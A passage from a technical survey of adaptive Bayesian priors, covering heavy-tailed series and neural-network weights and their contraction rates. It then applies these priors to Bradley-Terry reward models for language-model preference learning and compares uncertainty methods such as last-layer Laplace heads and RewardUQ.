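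When α is below β, the tail makes no difference, and the slow Gaussian rate, n^(−α/(2α+1)), applies for every p. Polynomial tails do not help either. *Heavy-tailed and Horseshoe priors for regression and sparse Besov rates* (Agapiou, Castillo and Egels, 2025) proves that with scales of k^(−1/2−α) and α below β, heavy-tailed priors converge more slowly than the minimax rate by a power of n. A user who is unsure about β is therefore better off choosing a prior that is too smooth, although with a Gaussian prior that would usually be the worse mistake.

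As p goes to zero, the exponent in the rate approaches the minimax exponent β/(2β+1), but p cannot equal zero. For small p, |x|^p/p is close to 1/p + log |x|, so the density approaches a multiple of 1/|x|, which has infinite total probability. Agapiou and colleagues instead let p fall slowly with k. With scales k^(−1/2−α), they set p_k = (log log k)/(log k) and obtain the minimax rate, up to logarithms, for every β below α. For full adaptation they combine

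σ_k = exp(−(log k)^(1+γ)) with p_k = c/(log k)^(1+γ),

where γ is any positive number and c is greater than 2.1. These tails need not be extreme at ordinary sample sizes. With γ = 1/2 and c just above 2.1, p_k is about 0.4 at k = 22 and 0.2 at k = 100.

### Simulated regressions

The 2026 paper tests these predictions in regression with one input. The true function is a sum of cosines with coefficients 1.5 k^(−3/2) sin k, which corresponds to β = 1, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1/4. Agapiou and colleagues set α = 2, so that the priors are too smooth, and average the error of the posterior mean over 100 simulated data sets. The last two columns of the table below show how much the error fell when the data grew tenfold and how much the rates predict it should fall, ignoring logarithmic factors.

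| Prior | Error, n = 400 | Error, n = 4,000 | Observed reduction | Predicted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 (Gaussian) | 0.119 | 0.074 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| p = 1 (Laplace) | 0.090 | 0.048 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| p = 1/2 | 0.081 | 0.040 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| p = 1/4 | 0.092 | 0.040 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Cauchy, scales with α = 2 | 0.081 | 0.039 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Cauchy, scales faster than any power | 0.071 | 0.035 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

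The reductions agree well with the theory, considering that there are only two sample sizes. But going from p = 1/2 to p = 1/4, which has the faster rate, made the fit worse at n = 400 and no better at n = 4,000. The rates ignore constants, and the constant seems to be larger for p = 1/4, so its errors would be smaller only with more data. Priors whose p decreases with k did about as well as p = 1/4. The Cauchy prior with fast-shrinking scales was the most accurate in the table at both sample sizes.

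Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that the design favours all the series priors, because these priors use the same cosines as the true function. With real data, the priors and the true function would not match in this way.

Heavier tails also take more computing time. The sampler represents each ζ_k as |ξ|^(2/p−1) ξ, where ξ is a normal variable. For p = 1/4, a ξ of 2 becomes 256 and a ξ of 3 becomes 6,561, so a small step in ξ can greatly change the function. Agapiou and colleagues had to use smaller steps, and therefore more iterations, for every non-Gaussian prior. However, they didn't need the extra layer of sampling that a random smoothness would require.

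A good average fit does not guarantee a good estimate of uncertainty. In an experiment with noisy measurements of a function's integral, Agapiou and Castillo compared a Gaussian prior with random α and two Student priors. The Student prior with scales that shrink faster than any power did at least as well as the Gaussian one, in both its mean and its 95% credible regions. The other Student prior, with α = 5 for a function of smoothness 1, eventually recovered the right shape but was overconfident except when the noise was very low. Its scales fall so quickly that almost all the uncertain coefficients stay near zero, which leaves little variation in the posterior. If a reward model chose new comparisons by posterior uncertainty, this overconfidence would make it skip pairs that should be compared.

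### Functions of uneven smoothness

Heavy-tailed priors also help when a function is smooth in most places and abrupt in a few. The theory uses wavelets, with 2^l of them at level l, each covering a stretch of width about 2^(−l). The coefficient of the kth wavelet at level l is f_lk. If a function has Hölder smoothness β, its coefficients are at most about 2^(−l(β+1/2)). This bound must hold at every location, so a single jump determines β for the whole function.

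Besov classes count the coefficients differently. For a number r between 1 and 2, they require

Σ_l 2^(rl(β + 1/2 − 1/r)) Σ_k |f_lk|^r < L^r

for some constant L. With r = 2 this is again the averaged smoothness that Agapiou and Castillo use for their first theorem. A smaller r gives less weight to a few large coefficients, so it admits functions with isolated rough spots.

A function with one jump illustrates the effect of r. At each level only a few wavelets overlap the jump, and their coefficients are of order 2^(−l/2). Level l therefore contributes about 2^(l(rβ−1)) to the sum, and the total is finite only if β is below 1/r. With r = 2, the function has smoothness just under 1/2 and the rate is about n^(−1/4), which is 0.10 at n = 10,000. The smoothness rises to just under 1 with r = 1, giving a rate of about n^(−1/3), or 0.046 at the same n.

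Agapiou and Castillo prove that their prior achieves the better rate, up to logarithms, without knowing β or r. The theorem is for white-noise regression and requires β > 1/r − 1/2, the weakest condition that keeps the functions square-integrable. Gaussian priors converge more slowly, by a power of n. At level 6, for example, there are 64 wavelets, and the few that overlap a jump of height 1 have coefficients of around 0.1, or ten times the noise standard deviation. A Gaussian prior with one scale per level must shrink all 64 coefficients by the same factor, so it either loses the jump or keeps the noise in the other sixty or so. A heavy-tailed prior can keep the large coefficients and shrink the rest.

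In 2025, Agapiou and colleagues extended the result to other measures of error, ranging from the average absolute error to measures that put more weight on the largest errors. Minimax theory divides these problems into three zones. In the regular zone, the best linear methods, which combine the measurements with fixed weights, achieve the minimax rate. In the intermediate zone, the rate is the same but linear methods can't reach it. In the sparse zone, the minimax rate is slower and depends on the measure of error as well as on β. The prior with fast-shrinking scales is nearly minimax in all three zones.

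The same paper no longer requires the ζ_k to have finite variance, a condition that had excluded the Cauchy distribution from the earlier regression theorems. It also gives the first contraction rates for horseshoe priors on the coefficients of a function. In one version, all coefficients up to k = n share a single scale of n^(−4) or smaller, and the rest are zero. For n = 10,000, the scale is at most 10^(−16), yet the posterior achieves the minimax rate with the smallest logarithmic factor that Cai's result allows. As in the one-coefficient example, such a tiny scale is harmless because even a Cauchy prior with that scale would keep measurements larger than about nine noise standard deviations.

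In simulations, Agapiou and colleagues found the method as accurate as leading software for this kind of problem, and sometimes more accurate. But sampling can be difficult. When Agapiou and Castillo fitted uneven functions with a general-purpose sampler that started from a random draw of the prior, the sampler stayed far from the true function even after very long runs. Starting it from the noisy data solved this. Comparisons do not provide a noisy copy of the reward, so a preference model would need another starting point, such as a simpler fitted model.

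### What the user must choose

This prior has no hyperparameters to estimate, but its scales and tail must still be chosen. The scales matter least, provided that they shrink fast enough. Agapiou and Castillo show that exp(−a(log k)^(1+δ)) gives the same rate, apart from logarithms, for any positive a and δ. They used δ = 1/2 in their simulations because it worked slightly better than δ = 1 at finite sample sizes. Using k^(−1/2−α) instead requires guessing an upper limit for β, and a very high guess risks overconfidence. For the tail, the simulations give no reason to go below p = 1/2 with a few thousand observations.

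For binary labels, the user also has to decide whether to temper the likelihood by raising it to a power below 1. The theorem holds for a power just below 1, and judging by the simulations, this hardly changes the fit.

The basis is the hardest choice. A wavelet basis can adapt only up to the smoothness of its wavelets, which users can make as high as they like. It also suits functions with local jumps, which a basis of waves represents poorly. But the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Combining four curves per input gives about a million terms for ten inputs, and even two per input gives more than 10^1,200 for an embedding with 4,096 coordinates, which is too many for any sampler. A neural network learns its own features instead of using a fixed basis. Agapiou and colleagues also prove adaptation for heavy-tailed weights in a network with one hidden layer.

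## Neural networks with heavy-tailed weights

In *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, Castillo and Egels (2024) put heavy-tailed priors on the weights of a deep network instead of on the coefficients of a fixed basis. They make the network larger than any level of smoothness would require and rely on the heavy tails so that the data determine which weights matter. Their theorems cover regression with Gaussian noise, not comparisons.

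### A wide network with tiny weights

For n observations, the network has about log n hidden layers of √n rectified linear units each. (The exact depth is (log n)^(1+δ), rounded up, for some small positive δ.) At n = 10,000 that means ten layers of 100 units, and with ten inputs the network has about 92,000 weights, or nine for every observation. The prior draws each weight independently as

θ_k = σ ζ_k, with σ = exp(−(log n)^(2(1+δ))),

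where ζ_k has a symmetric density with roughly polynomial tails, such as a Cauchy or Student density. At n = 10,000 the scale σ is about 10^(−37), even with δ close to zero.

The width has to be at least √n because the user doesn't know β. For a β-smooth function of d inputs, a network of this depth needs a width of about n^(d/(2(2β+d))). The exponent is below one half for every β and d, so √n is always enough. A narrower network would fail on some functions. With ten inputs, for example, a width of n^(1/4) is enough only for functions with β of at least 5. Extra width doesn't worsen the rate, and Castillo and Egels allow the width to be n raised to any power of at least one half.

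The tiny scale prevents overfitting. In the worst case, with all the weights near 1, a change in one first-layer weight can grow by a factor of 10^18 through ten layers of 100 units, so the unneeded weights have to be extremely close to zero. Under a Cauchy prior with this scale, the chance that any of the 92,000 weights exceeds 10^(−20) is about one in a trillion. The heavy tails still allow the needed weights to be large. A weight of 1 has a negative log density of about 86 under this prior, which enough data can overcome, compared with about 10^73 under a Gaussian prior with the same scale.

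Castillo and Egels also allow scales that depend on a weight's position, which may work better in small samples. If a weight connects the ith unit of one layer to the jth unit of the layer before, its scale can be as large as exp(−(log m)^(2(1+δ))), where m is the larger of i and j. With δ near zero, this limit is 1 when m = 1, about 0.005 when m = 10 and about 6 × 10^(−10) when m = 100. Some weights can then be large without being in the extreme tail of their distribution.

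### Adapting to smoothness and dimension together

For a true function with compositional structure, Castillo and Egels prove that the tempered posterior contracts at the minimax rate with n replaced by n/(log n)^γ, where γ is just above 3 for polynomial tails. The prior does not use the smoothness or the number of inputs per step, and it has no hyperparameters to sample. For the reward built from ten attributes, with two inputs per step and β = 2, the bound at n = 10,000 is about 0.43, ignoring constants. The deep horseshoe Gaussian process has almost the same bound, so heavy-tailed weights simplify the prior without improving the guarantee.

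The depth can't grow much faster than log n, because the precision the proof requires in each weight increases exponentially with depth. The prior sets no weight to zero, but the proof uses a sparse approximating network, with few nonzero weights and none larger than a power of n. In the ten-attribute example, the number of nonzero weights is of order n^(1/3), or about 22 at n = 10,000, ignoring constants. The posterior only has to give enough probability to networks near this one, so there is no need to identify which weights are exactly zero.

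The tempering power ρ can be any fixed value below 1. To bound the squared error, Castillo and Egels also clip the fitted functions at a known upper limit on the size of the true function. They extend the result to the ordinary posterior by using the same special prior on the noise variance as Castillo and Randrianarisoa, and they conjecture that this prior isn't necessary.

A second theorem covers inputs that lie on a low-dimensional set, such as a curved surface in a high-dimensional space. The rate then depends on the dimension of the set, up to an arbitrarily small increase, instead of the number of coordinates. If 4,096-dimensional inputs lay on a ten-dimensional surface and β were 1, the rate at n = 10,000 would be about 0.46, compared with 0.998 for a method that couldn't use the surface. But the theorem requires a network of width n, which means more than 900 million weights at this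 sample size. It also requires the inputs to lie exactly on the set. For inputs merely close to a surface of dimension d*, Castillo and Egels sketch an argument in which the effective dimension grows to the order of d* log d. With d = 4,096, that could raise the effective dimension from ten to about 80.

A third theorem allows the smoothness to vary by direction and location. Its conditions are hard to meet when there are many inputs, because the reciprocals of the smoothness values must sum to less than 2. With ten equally smooth inputs, the smoothness β would have to exceed 5.

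### A variational posterior

Sampling the exact posterior of a large network is likely to be intractable, because the posterior has many separate peaks in a space of very high dimension. Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It chooses the distribution Q, from a simpler family, that is closest to the tempered posterior. With a noise variance of 1, this Q minimises

(ρ/2) · E_Q[Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))²] + KL(Q, prior),

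where E_Q averages over networks drawn from Q, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from the prior. Castillo and Egels use a mean-field family, in which the weights are independent and each has the prior's density with its own centre and spread. The optimiser therefore fits two numbers per weight, or about 184,000 in the example.

They prove that the best Q achieves the same adaptive rate as the tempered posterior. The theorem requires ζ_k to have finite variance, which excludes the Cauchy distribution, and every weight to have the same scale σ. Because of these conditions, each large weight adds a lot to the divergence. For example, with a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom and n = 10,000, moving one weight from near zero to near 1 adds about 250. To offset this, the weight has to reduce the sum of squared errors by more than 500,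 when noise alone contributes about 10,000. The variational posterior may therefore underfit at this sample size, despite its good rate.

The theorem also assumes that the optimiser finds the best Q, which is hard to guarantee for a neural network. Castillo and Egels report no simulations and note that most variational algorithms were designed for Gaussian priors. A mean-field Q discards the correlations between weights, so its uncertainty estimates may be poor even when its predictions are good.

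### One hidden layer and a shrinking tail index

Agapiou and colleagues study a much simpler network in their 2026 paper. It has one input, and its output is

f(x) = b + Σ w_k (x − k/N)₊,

where (u)₊ is u if u is positive and zero otherwise, and k runs from 0 to N − 1. Each unit changes the slope of f at the point k/N, and w_k is the size of the change. The locations of the kinks are fixed, so only the weights w_k and the constant b are random. The network is really a series prior with kinked lines in place of waves, and it doesn't learn features from the data.

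The weights have a common scale σ and independent p-exponential distributions, in which smaller values of p give heavier tails. For a true function with β = 1 and n = 10,000, about 22 kinks would be enough, but the theorem uses about 10,000. With

p = 2/log n and σ = n^(−t) for some t > 2.5,

the tempered posterior contracts at the minimax rate times √(log n) for every β up to 2, without knowing β. At n = 10,000, p is about 0.22, σ is at most 10^(−10), and the bound for β = 1 is about 0.14, ignoring constants. The limit of 2 comes from the straight segments. With N kinks, their error on a smooth curve shrinks like N^(−2) at best, and extra derivatives don't help.

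If p stays fixed, the rate is slower than minimax by a power of n that shrinks with p. Agapiou and colleagues tested this on the same simulated function, with β = 1, that they used for their series priors. The table below omits their networks whose scale requires knowing β. Its last column gives the reduction implied by the theorem's rate, ignoring logarithms.

| Prior on the weights | Width | Error, n = 400 | Error, n = 4,000 | Observed reduction | Reduction in the bound |
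|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 (Gaussian) | √n | 0.857 | 0.902 | none | none |
| p = 1 (Laplace) | √n | 0.347 | 0.347 | none | none |
| p = 1/2 | √n | 0.100 | 0.080 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| p = 1/4 | √n | 0.068 | 0.050 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| p shrinking with n | √n | 0.073 | 0.048 | 1.5 | not covered |
| p shrinking with n | n | 0.068 | 0.027 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The Gaussian network's error at n = 4,000 is about two thirds the size of the function. Its error grew because the prior's scale shrinks with n. Going from 400 to 4,000 observations gave the data ten times as much weight but made the prior about 63 times as precise, so the prior outweighed the data. The network in the last row had the lowest error in the study at n = 4,000, below the best series prior's 0.035, although the design favoured the series priors.

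Agapiou and colleagues found that the scale in the theorem's main settings, n^(−2.5), is too small at these sample sizes and makes the fit too smooth. The winning network used another pair of settings that their proof also covers, with a larger scale and a p of about 0.57 at n = 400 and 0.35 at n = 4,000. The simulation supports combining many units with heavy tails, but it tests only one function of one input, so it doesn't show that the network adapts to different values of β.

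### Other ways to leave the width open

Heavy tails aren't the only way for a network prior to adapt. Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel (2026), in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*, make the width random, as Shen and Ghosal did with the number of terms in a series. They might, for example, give width k a probability of 2^(−k), and then draw the weights of a network with one hidden layer. The tempered posterior contracts in Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between the predicted distributions of the data, at

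((log n)/n)^(2β/(2β+d))

for every β up to 1. With clipping at a level estimated from the data, the average squared error has the matching rate when the inputs cover the whole domain.

The weights may have Student, Gaussian or even uniform distributions. In the Gaussian version, the output weights have variance k^(3/d), which grows with the width of the network. With one input and 22 units, their standard deviation is about 100. All three versions work because they give enough prior probability to the neighbourhood of a good network at every width. Heavy tails aren't essential for this, but with them the scale doesn't have to be adjusted to the width.

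The prior of Nguyen and colleagues also stays the same as data accumulate. Castillo and Egels change both the width and the scale with n, as do Agapiou and colleagues in their network theorem, so a user who collects more data has to change the prior. However, with a random width, a sampler has to move between networks of different sizes. Castillo and Egels chose a fixed architecture to avoid this.

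### Depth and the tail index

Developers usually start training from Gaussian weights, not Cauchy ones. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that depth may have an effect similar to heavy tails. They cite several proofs that, in a network with independent Gaussian weights, the output of layer L has tails like those of a p-exponential distribution with p = 2/L.

A chain with one unit per layer shows where this comes from. Its output is the input multiplied by L independent normal variables, at least while every unit is active. The likeliest way for the product to reach a large value x is for each factor to be about x^(1/L), and the probability of that is roughly

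exp(−(L/2) x^(2/L)).

Two layers therefore give Laplace-like tails, and eight layers give p = 1/4. A depth of log n gives p = 2/log n, which is the value in the theorem for shallow networks. Castillo and Egels use about this depth for their heavy-tailed networks.

The result about the tails is proved, as is adaptation for the shallow network with p-exponential weights. Agapiou and colleagues only suggest that depth makes ordinary Gaussian networks adapt, and they call this suggestion informal. Their shallow prior matches the tail of a single output of the deep network but treats the weights as independent, whereas the outputs of a real deep network depend on shared weights. They know of no contraction theorem for overparameterised deep networks with Gaussian weights and leave the question to future work.

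The analogy may also fail because the output of a network with Gaussian weights approaches a Gaussian process as the network becomes very wide at a fixed depth, and a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel does not adapt. Any benefit from depth may therefore depend on how depth grows relative to width. The theorem for shallow networks also needs a very small scale, which the tail result alone doesn't provide.

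### Networks trained to a single set of weights

These theorems describe a posterior, which spreads probability over many networks, or the best variational approximation to it. None of them applies to a reward model that gradient descent has trained to a single set of weights. Starting training from heavy-tailed random weights changes only the starting point, and the prior has no further influence unless the training objective includes it.

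Adding the prior as a penalty doesn't solve the problem. With p-exponential weights, the most probable network minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to Σ |w_k/σ|^p / p. For p below 1, the penalty rises infinitely steeply from zero, so zero is a local minimum for each weight, even if a larger value would fit the data much better. In the shallow network, setting every w_k to zero is a local minimum for any data set. Most of the posterior probability can still be on networks with large weights, but gradient descent may never reach them. For ordinary trained networks, choosing the size using held-out data has a clearer theoretical basis.

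There is some evidence that heavy-tailed priors describe the weights of trained networks better than Gaussian priors do. Castillo and Egels cite a 2022 study by Fortuin and co-authors, who found that the weights of fully connected networks become more heavy-tailed during training by stochastic gradient descent. With Gaussian priors, Bayesian networks often predict best when the likelihood is raised to a power above 1, whereas the theorems use a power below 1. This effect tended to disappear with Laplace and Student priors, which predicted well at any power. The finding suggests that the Gaussian prior is a poor match for these networks, but it doesn't show that training adapts to smoothness.

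More recently, *From Overfitting to Reliability* (2025) gave network weights a Student distribution and tested the method on public regression benchmarks from the UCI repository. The heavy tails serve a different purpose there, which is to make the model robust to extreme values early in training. The distribution approaches a normal one as its degrees of freedom increase, whereas the adaptation theorems need tails that stay heavy around a tiny scale, so these experiments do not test the theorems directly. Real benchmarks also have no known β, so good accuracy on them alone cannot show that the method adapts.

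## Adaptive priors on comparison labels and language-model embeddings

The adaptation theorems for deep Gaussian processes and heavy-tailed priors apply to data in which each input has its own numerical measurement or label. A language-model reward model instead learns from choices between two answers, and its inputs are embeddings with thousands of coordinates. Much of the regression theory seems to carry over to comparison labels. Whether it carries over to embeddings is harder to assess, because nobody knows how smooth human preferences are as a function of any particular embedding.

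### The information in one comparison

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability p that A beats B as a function of the reward difference Δ = r(A) − r(B). The label y is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. The slope of the label's log-likelihood in Δ is y − p, which has variance p(1 − p). This variance is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a label determines Δ. A numerical measurement of Δ with noise variance v has information 1/v, so one comparison gives as much information as one measurement with a noise standard deviation of 1/√(p(1 − p)).

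| Reward difference | Better answer wins | Information | Equivalent noise (standard deviation) | Repeats needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 2.3 | 20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 3.1 | 38 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 7.5 | 226 |

A label at a difference of 4 therefore carries about one-fourteenth as much information as a label at a tie. If the better answer wins 84% of the time, 10,000 comparisons carry as much information as about 1,340 measurements of the difference with a noise standard deviation of 1. At β = d = 1, this smaller effective sample size raises the regression rate from 0.046 to about 0.09, ignoring other constants.

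A pair of answers with a large reward difference is good for finding the better answer but poor for measuring the difference. At a difference of 4, a single comparison picks the better answer 98% of the time. At a difference of 0.2, a majority vote needs about 270 comparisons to be right 95% of the time. Luo and colleagues attribute much of the success of RLHF to clear human preferences. This makes sense when the goal is to choose the best answer, but estimating the reward function depends more on pairs with similar rewards.

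### From choice probabilities to reward differences

Regression theorems bound the squared error of the fitted function. For comparisons, the natural measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the true reward difference is a and the fitted one is b, a Taylor expansion gives the divergence per comparison as

½ q(1 − q)(a − b)²,

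where q is the probability of winning at some difference between a and b. Since q(1 − q) is never above 1/4, the divergence is at most (a − b)²/8. If no difference exceeds 4 in size, q(1 − q) is also at least 0.0177, so

0.0088 (a − b)² ≤ divergence ≤ 0.125 (a − b)².

With bounded rewards, the divergence and the squared error therefore shrink at the same rate. But the ratio of the two constants grows exponentially with the largest reward difference allowed, from 14 for differences up to 4 to about 5,500 for differences up to 10. An average divergence of 0.001 guarantees a root-mean-square error of at most 0.34 when the limit is 4, and at most 6.6 when it is 10.

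### Which parts of the regression proofs carry over

A contraction proof requires the prior to put enough probability near the true function. If the reward is off by at most ε, reward differences are off by at most 2ε, so the divergence per comparison is at most (2ε)²/8 = ε²/2. The bound is the same for a numerical rating with a noise variance of 1. The prior-probability calculations for regression therefore apply to comparisons essentially unchanged for Gaussian processes, deep Gaussian processes, heavy-tailed series and networks with heavy-tailed weights.

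For tempered posteriors, the general theory requires little else. If the pairs are an independent random sample, these posteriors should contract around the true choice probabilities at the adaptive rate for d inputs, not 2d. Nobody seems to have written out a proof. The closest published result is the classification theorem of Agapiou and Castillo, in which each label depends on one input instead of on the difference between two.

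Proofs for ordinary posteriors also need sets of limited complexity, which are hard to construct for deep Gaussian processes. The known sets for single Gaussian processes limit the worst-case error, so they should carry over. *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors* (2008) applies the same theory to regression and classification. In both, the contraction rate depends on how much prior probability lies near zero and how well certain functions associated with the prior approximate the truth.

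Two methods that handle ordinary posteriors under heavier-tailed or deeper priors do not work for comparison labels. The first, Agapiou and Castillo's coefficient-by-coefficient calculation, cannot be done with binary labels such as comparisons. The second puts a special prior on the noise variance, but the Bradley-Terry model has no separate noise variance because the unit of reward already fixes how random the choices are.

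Recovering reward differences from choice probabilities requires bounded rewards. A smooth function on the unit cube is always bounded, but Gaussian and heavy-tailed priors allow fitted rewards of any size. One solution is to clip the rewards at a known limit before computing the choice probabilities, much as Castillo and Egels clip their regression functions. The limit should be modest, since the guarantee weakens exponentially as the limit grows.

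If both answers are independent draws from one distribution, a bound on errors in reward differences also bounds the error in the reward, apart from the additive constant. This is because the average of (e(A) − e(B))², where e is the error in the fitted reward, is twice the variance of e. When both answers respond to the same prompt, the prior determines the offset between prompts.

The argument above assumes that earlier choices do not influence which pair comes next, so it excludes active learning, which looks for informative pairs. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, prove that for a fixed list of items the posterior still converges under active learning, with an error of order 1/√K after K comparisons. Their method sometimes picks a random pair, which keeps every part of the list under comparison.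 They estimate one score per item under a Gaussian prior, rather than a function whose smoothness could be unknown, so extending their proof to an unknown reward function would be a new problem.

### Heavy tails and one-sided evidence

Heavy-tailed priors have a further difficulty with comparisons. A measurement makes values far above or below it very improbable, but a win for A only makes low values of Δ improbable, and the likelihood is almost flat for large positive values.

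Suppose Δ has a Cauchy prior with scale 1. After A wins once, the posterior probability that Δ exceeds 10 is about 6%. After A wins ten times out of ten, it is about 25%, and the posterior mean is undefined because the posterior keeps the prior's tail. Under a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of exceeding 10 is negligible in both cases.

The same can happen to a whole reward function. When most answers appear in only one comparison, a flexible model can often score every winner above its opponent. Multiplying these scores by a large number improves the fit, so only the prior limits their size. Choice probabilities remain well defined, which is one reason a theorem about them is easier to prove. A user could report median rewards, clip the reward function or choose a Student distribution with a finite mean.

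Gaussian priors on network weights can also perform poorly. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) tests a network with independent standard normal priors on its weights, using noise-free comparisons generated from the one-input function √x + 0.42 sin(2x). The network fitted badly after 100 comparisons and much better after 2,000. The paper attributes the poor fit to a conflict between independent priors and the arbitrary scale of rewards. It also reports that after 100 comparisons the posterior of each weight looked almost the same as its prior. This is weaker evidence than the poor fit, because swapping hidden units changes the individual weights but not the function, so the data may determine the function well while leaving individual weights uncertain. The test did not include heavy-tailed weights.

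### Smoothness in thousands of dimensions

Sun and colleagues assume that the true reward is a function of the embedding. Under this assumption, two answers with the same vector must have the same reward, even if people can tell them apart. If the embedding leaves out something people care about, such as a factual error, no prior on functions of the embedding can recover it.

The embedding can also change β. For example, the reward √u has β = 1/2 as a function of a feature u between 0 and 1, but it is linear if the embedding contains √u instead of u. Fine-tuning the language model changes the embedding, and therefore β, during training.

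Distance becomes uninformative if points fill a high-dimensional cube. The distance between two random points in a 4,096-dimensional cube is about 26.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. Even among 100,000 random points, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 25 away. A Gaussian process with a single length scale would therefore treat all the points as almost equally related.

Real embeddings presumably do not fill the cube, since a language model produces them from text and their coordinates depend on one another. Their intrinsic dimension, d*, is the number of directions in which they vary locally. If 100,000 points cover a d*-dimensional set evenly, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is very roughly 100,000^(−1/d*) of the width of the set. That is 10% for d* = 5, 32% for d* = 10 and 56% for d* = 20. Castillo and Egels prove that heavy-tailed networks can benefit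 from a low intrinsic dimension in regression, but their theorem does not determine d* for any language model. One could estimate d* by counting the neighbours within some radius of a point, since doubling the radius multiplies the count by about 2^d*. Most data sets compare answers to the same prompt, so the intrinsic dimension among answers to one prompt matters as well as the overall one.

The reward may also be simpler than the set of embeddings. Many reward models compute it as a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, r = θᵀz, where z is the embedding and θ contains the weights. Such a reward varies in only one direction, and its estimation error is of order √(d/n) for d weights and n comparisons. With 4,096 weights and 60,000 comparisons, that is 0.26, ignoring constants, compared with 0.997 for the general class of functions with β = 1. A linear head is accurate only if the reward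 is already close to linear in the language model's embedding. In that case, pretraining and fine-tuning have already done most of the adaptation that would otherwise be left to the prior.

### Last-layer Laplace reward models

Computing Bayesian uncertainty also takes little computation with a linear head. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) trains a reward model in the usual way and then applies Laplace's approximation only to the final layer. With the rest of the network fixed, the method computes the exact matrix of second derivatives for the head, which has about 512 parameters, and inverts this matrix to get the posterior covariance. It uses the posterior to choose the next comparison, favoring a mix of candidates that look strong and candidates whose chance of beating the current best is uncertain.

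They tested the method on simulated comparisons from the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation problem with a narrow curved valley. With two inputs, its final error was on average 44% lower than that of a Gaussian process. With ten inputs, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the neural method completed all 4,000. These experiments mainly test how much computation the methods need, because both had a ten-hour limit. They do not test rough rewards, because the Rosenbrock function is a polynomial and therefore smooth. The researchers also tested the method on human preference data from the HH-RLHF data set, using a small language model, Pythia-70M, and report better sample efficiency than with standard RLHF.

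This kind of model puts a Gaussian prior with precision λ on each weight. This is equivalent to a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, which has no length scale. If the variance of the embeddings along their kth principal direction falls like k^(−1−2α), the head has a Gaussian series prior with smoothness α. Pretraining determines α, so the only remaining setting is λ, which controls how many directions the model can learn from the data.

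Tuning λ can provide some adaptation. In the white-noise model, a suitable λ gives the minimax rate for any β up to 1 + 2α, even when α is wrong. Achieving this rate requires a good way to choose λ, and the result would cover only rewards linear in the embedding. Cercola and colleagues do not present their method as a way to infer smoothness.

### The methods in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate the uncertainty of a language-model reward. Two are ensembles, which train several models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. The third uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and the fourth is a Bayesian linear head.

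| Method | Source of uncertainty | Prior or penalty | Inference about smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on a fixed embedding | Penalty for moving weights away from their random starting values | None; a grid search sets the penalty |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small trainable matrices throughout the language model | The same penalty | None, although training changes the embedding |
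| Dropout | 20 random dropout patterns in a model trained directly on preferences | Penalty for departing from a reference model | None; a grid search sets the dropout rate |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace's approximation | Gaussian prior with precision λ | None; a grid search picks λ from three values |

The penalty in the ensembles resembles a Gaussian prior centred on each random starting point. For two of the ten base models, the search set this penalty to zero for the ensemble of heads. Every head has two layers of 128 units, so the comparison does not test whether the data can determine the right size for a head.

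The three values of λ for the linear head are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. In the series calculation with α = 1, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.001 increases the number of usable directions by a factor of about 4.6. The search can therefore adjust complexity a little, but it picks the settings by a score that combines accuracy and confidence, not by how well they match the smoothness of the reward.

The search used about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback for training and 1,000 for validation. The final tests used the public benchmark RewardBench. The researchers also trained on two other data sets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The base models were general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. UltraFeedback's labels come from AI feedback, so the main experiment does not measure how well the methods fit human choices.

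*RewardUQ* reports the expected calibration error of the predicted probabilities, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency of wins. This error was below 0.1 for all methods on two representative Qwen3 models. The error of the confidence bounds, which counts only violations of the bounds, was below 0.01 on those two models and typically below 0.04 elsewhere. The ensemble of heads had a much larger bound error on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which the paper suggests may be due to overfitting.

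A model can have a low calibration error without having learned the right amount of detail. *RewardUQ* evaluates every pair in both orders, so a model that always predicts 50% has a calibration error of zero. A model that always gives bounds of 0% and 100% also never violates them. The paper therefore ranks the methods by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. By this score, the linear head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better after training on UltraFeedback.

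The choice of base model made a larger difference. Methods that keep the embedding fixed did much better with the Skywork models, which their developers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. This is consistent with a good embedding making the reward simpler, but it could also be due to the extra data, which is over 400 times the size of UltraFeedback.

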